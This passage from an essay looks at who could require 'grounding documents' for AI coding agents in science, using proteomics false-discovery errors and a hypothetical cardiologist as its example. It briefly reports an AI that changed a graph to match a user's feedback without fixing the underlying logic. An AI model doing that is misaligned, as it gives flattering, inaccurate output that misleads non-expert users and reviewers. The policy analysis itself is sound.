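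The app also does less than its reputation suggests. *Vibe-Reporting Comes to Omics?* (Julian, 2026) notes that it starts from a table of protein amounts produced by other software, so it never has to identify a protein or estimate an FDR for identifications. Julian also reports that in another project, Meyer caught an AI changing a graph to match his feedback instead of fixing the underlying logic. Someone without Meyer's expertise would probably have accepted the graph.

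Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, warn that people can't review what they don't understand. King, Abowd and colleagues (2026), in *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development*, advise users to learn the field or work with someone who knows it. These guides for scientists give sound advice, but GROUNDING.md is meant for people who haven't followed it.

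Non-specialist users find a refusal just as hard to judge. Suppose the agent declines to keep every match with a score above 50 and cites the hard constraint on false discovery. A user who doesn't know what a decoy is can't tell a correct refusal from a false alarm, but can see that the analysis isn't finished. The user can delete the grounding document or open another tool in a minute. If the second tool does what the user asked, the first will seem broken. If the agent offers a valid alternative, the user has less reason to leave, though the alternative may produce a shorter and more disappointing list of proteins.

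### Who could impose a requirement?

As of December 2026, no journal, funder, data archive, research institution or AI company appears to require a grounding document. Each could require one, but at a different point in the work.

| Party | What it can see | When it can act | Its penalty | Whom it never reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | The paper and sometimes the code | After the analysis | Rejection | Anyone who doesn't submit |
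| Funders | Plans and progress reports | Before the award, then yearly | Withheld money | Anyone without a grant |
| Data archives | Deposited files and descriptions | At deposit | No accession number | Anyone who keeps the data private |
| Research institutions | Work on their own computers, if they look | At any time | Loss of access, or discipline | Outsiders, and staff using private accounts |
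| Makers of models and scaffolds | The session, through their software | While the agent works | A blocked step | People using other tools |

**Journals** mostly regulate AI through disclosure. In early 2026, the major publishers listed in the University of Göttingen's *AI Transparency Requirements for Journal Submissions* required authors to disclose AI use and did not accept AI as an author. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* allows AI agents under human oversight and holds authors accountable for the result. Under *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), AI may recommend a statistical test if the authors verify the recommendation and disclose it. A clinician may be able to disclose the recommendation honestly but not to verify it.

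Some journals also check code. Springer Nature's *code policy* entitles reviewers to ask for it, and the Nature journals are among those that require authors to submit it for peer review. A proteomics expert with enough time could find badly built decoys by reading the code. Rerunning it, as the American Economic Association does, would not reveal them, because a program that wrongly reports 1% would give the same result again.

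Journals may find it hard to keep up with AI agents. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them. AI reviewers could take on some of the work, but they consistently miss some issues that human reviewers catch. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), 28% of these issues concerned statistical and scientific interpretation.

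**Funders** can act before anyone writes code. Under its main rule on AI, the NIH has declined since September 2025 to consider applications that AI has substantially developed. Its data management plans are a more promising place to require a grounding document, because they must already describe the project's tools and software. The plan could name the document and its version, and the funder could withhold payment if the researcher didn't follow the plan, though its staff would still find it hard to check the code.

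**Data archives** have an advantage over most journals and funders because they often specialise. Staff at the proteomics archive PRIDE know what a decoy is. They could ask depositors which grounding document their software used, and recalculate the ratio of decoys to targets whenever the deposit included both. Refusing an accession number would be a serious penalty because most proteomics journals require one. The staff would still see the results only after the analysis was over.

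**Research institutions** can require a grounding document even for work that nobody publishes. With Claude Code, for example, an organisation's IT staff can install a context file that loads on every computer they manage. A hospital could add the proteomics file to it and install a hook that runs the tests. However, most hospitals could not judge a dispute about decoys, so they would have to rely on a file that the field had already approved. They also could not stop an employee from using a personal laptop.

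**Makers of models and scaffolds** are the only ones who could load the file for every user of their product. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now maintains the AGENTS.md format, which OpenAI handed over in December 2025. The format has no required content, so the foundation would have to change its approach to require a scientific file. AI companies also serve hundreds of fields and have no authority to settle questions in any of them. They could avoid most of these questions by loading whatever a recognised standards body publishes, as web browsers rely on outside authorities to verify websites. They would still have to decide which bodies to recognise and detect that a request for "proteins that differ between patients" needs the proteomics file.

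Companies and research groups that build tools for one field can more easily require a grounding document. The neuroimaging platform in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* takes its hard constraints partly from community validators and from records of when a method is known to fail. *MSRyzen* (2026) presents a proteomics agent that turns plain-language requests into complete analyses. By tuning the settings automatically, the agent found 3.6% to 15.8% more protein forms than the default settings did at a stated FDR of 1%. The gain is real only if the tuning didn't also weaken the error control. Specialised tools protect the people who choose them, but a non-specialist may open the general-purpose agent they already use.

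### From a clinician's prompt to a publication

Suppose a cardiologist with no training in proteomics has blood samples from 40 patients, half of whom responded to a drug. A laboratory runs the samples through a mass spectrometer and sends back the raw files. The cardiologist asks a coding agent to write a program that identifies the proteins and shows which ones differ between the two groups.

The program it writes has two faults. It builds its decoys badly, like the home-made search program, and so understates its FDR. It also compares 2,000 proteins between the groups and keeps every difference with a p-value below 0.05, without the correction that Meyer requested. If the drug response had nothing to do with any of these proteins, the program would still be expected to report:

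$$2{,}000 \times 0.05 = 100 \text{ false differences}$$

The cardiologist sees a clear graph with about a hundred interesting proteins, some of which are bound to have a plausible connection to the heart.

The funder had the first chance to intervene, and could have made the award conditional on using the grounding document or having a proteomics adviser. The hospital's ethics committee probably reviewed the use of patient samples, but it had no particular reason to ask about software that didn't exist yet.

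The scaffold maker or the hospital could have loaded the proteomics file and required an entrapment test while the agent was writing the program. The decoys were easiest to fix then, because the cardiologist had not yet seen any results or become attached to them. The missing correction is different because the proteomics draft doesn't yet cover this later statistical analysis, which Palmblad and colleagues list as something to add.

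The cardiologist then deposits the data in PRIDE, which checks that the required files are there and issues an accession number, and submits the paper to a cardiology journal with an honest statement about the use of AI. If all the reviewers are cardiologists, they may not ask for the code. Reviewers at a proteomics journal would be more likely to question the error rate, so the author's choice of journal partly determines how much relevant expertise the reviewers have. After publication, another group could find the mistake, but only if they took the trouble to download the raw files and check them.

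### The same tool without a publication

Suppose the cardiologist never writes a paper and instead uses the program to help decide which patients should get the drug. No journal or archive would see the work. A funder might hear of it if a grant paid for the project, but only the scaffold maker and the hospital could reliably intervene.

*The VIBE-HI framework* suggests how a hospital might handle such a tool. If the tool used identifiable patient data, it would need formal testing, a partnering software engineer, and named clinical and engineering owners. If a clinician could act on the result without verifying it, professional engineers would have to write and validate the code. The framework is a proposal that nobody has formally validated, and it would bind the cardiologist only if the hospital adopted it and someone told the hospital about the tool.

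Hospital staff already build software this way for less risky jobs. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* describes an application that helps one medical physics department track the radioactive seeds it uses in cancer treatment. Physicists supervised its development throughout. The work involved no human subjects, so it was exempt from ethics committee approval, one of the hospital's usual checks.

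*The VIBE-HI framework* found no documented case of harm from a clinical tool built like this. But such tools only began to appear in journals in 2025, and people might not trace a poor treatment decision back to a faulty protein list, so the absence of reported cases is fairly weak evidence that these tools are safe.

### The case against a mandate

The most obvious objection to a mandate is the work it would require. Volunteers would have to write and maintain a file for each field, and someone would have to check compliance. The cardiologist's project alone might need separate files for proteomics, statistics and clinical research. Loading a short file takes little effort, so a mandate would be easiest to carry out if scaffolds loaded the files and ran the tests automatically. Asking authors only to state which version they used would be easier still, but that could easily become another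 form that authors fill in and nobody reads. A sensible start would be a few rules that a program can check and whose violation ruins a result.

A mandate could also freeze a field's methods. An outdated rule in a voluntary file is a nuisance, but if journals and funders require the file, a researcher with a better method may be unable to publish it or get funding to develop it. Numbered releases help only if the standards body issues them promptly. A better safeguard would be to let authors depart from a rule if they say so and give evidence for the alternative. The Nature journals' checklist allowed for this kind of disclosure. The agent could record each departure automatically, so that reviewers would learn of it even if the user didn't understand it. For a clinical tool, a declared departure should need an expert's approval, because there may be no reviewer to check it.

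The people with the most expertise to write the rules often develop the established programs, and might favour rules that their own software already satisfies. Palmblad and colleagues would allow a grounding document to refer to "well-vetted community packages", which could save agents from rebuilding them badly but could also turn a scientific standard into a list of approved products. Requiring programs to pass a public test, whoever wrote them, would reduce this risk, as would publishing the conflicts of interest of those writing the rules. An open comment period is less reassuring, because several recent proteomics standards received no public comments. But without a shared standard, whichever company publishes the most convenient library may end up setting the rules.

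The hardest objection to answer concerns responsibility. Palmblad and colleagues hope that the file will give confidence to developers, reviewers and users of the software. Some of that confidence would be misplaced. The cardiologist could say that the agent had followed the official rules, and a reviewer might look less carefully for the same reason.

Following the rules doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion, even when the agent makes no mistakes. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing personas reached opposite conclusions on the same research questions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged analyses on both sides to be free of major methodological errors. A user could steer an agent towards a preferred answer in the same way without breaking any hard constraints.

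Publishers already hold authors accountable for whatever their AI tools produce, and a mandate for grounding documents could include the same rule. But accountability doesn't give the cardiologist the expertise to check a decoy search. For work that affects patients, requiring a named proteomics expert to share responsibility for the program would be more useful, though it would bring back some of the expense and delay that coding agents were supposed to remove. For an exploratory analysis that nobody will act on, the grounding document and an automatic test may be enough.
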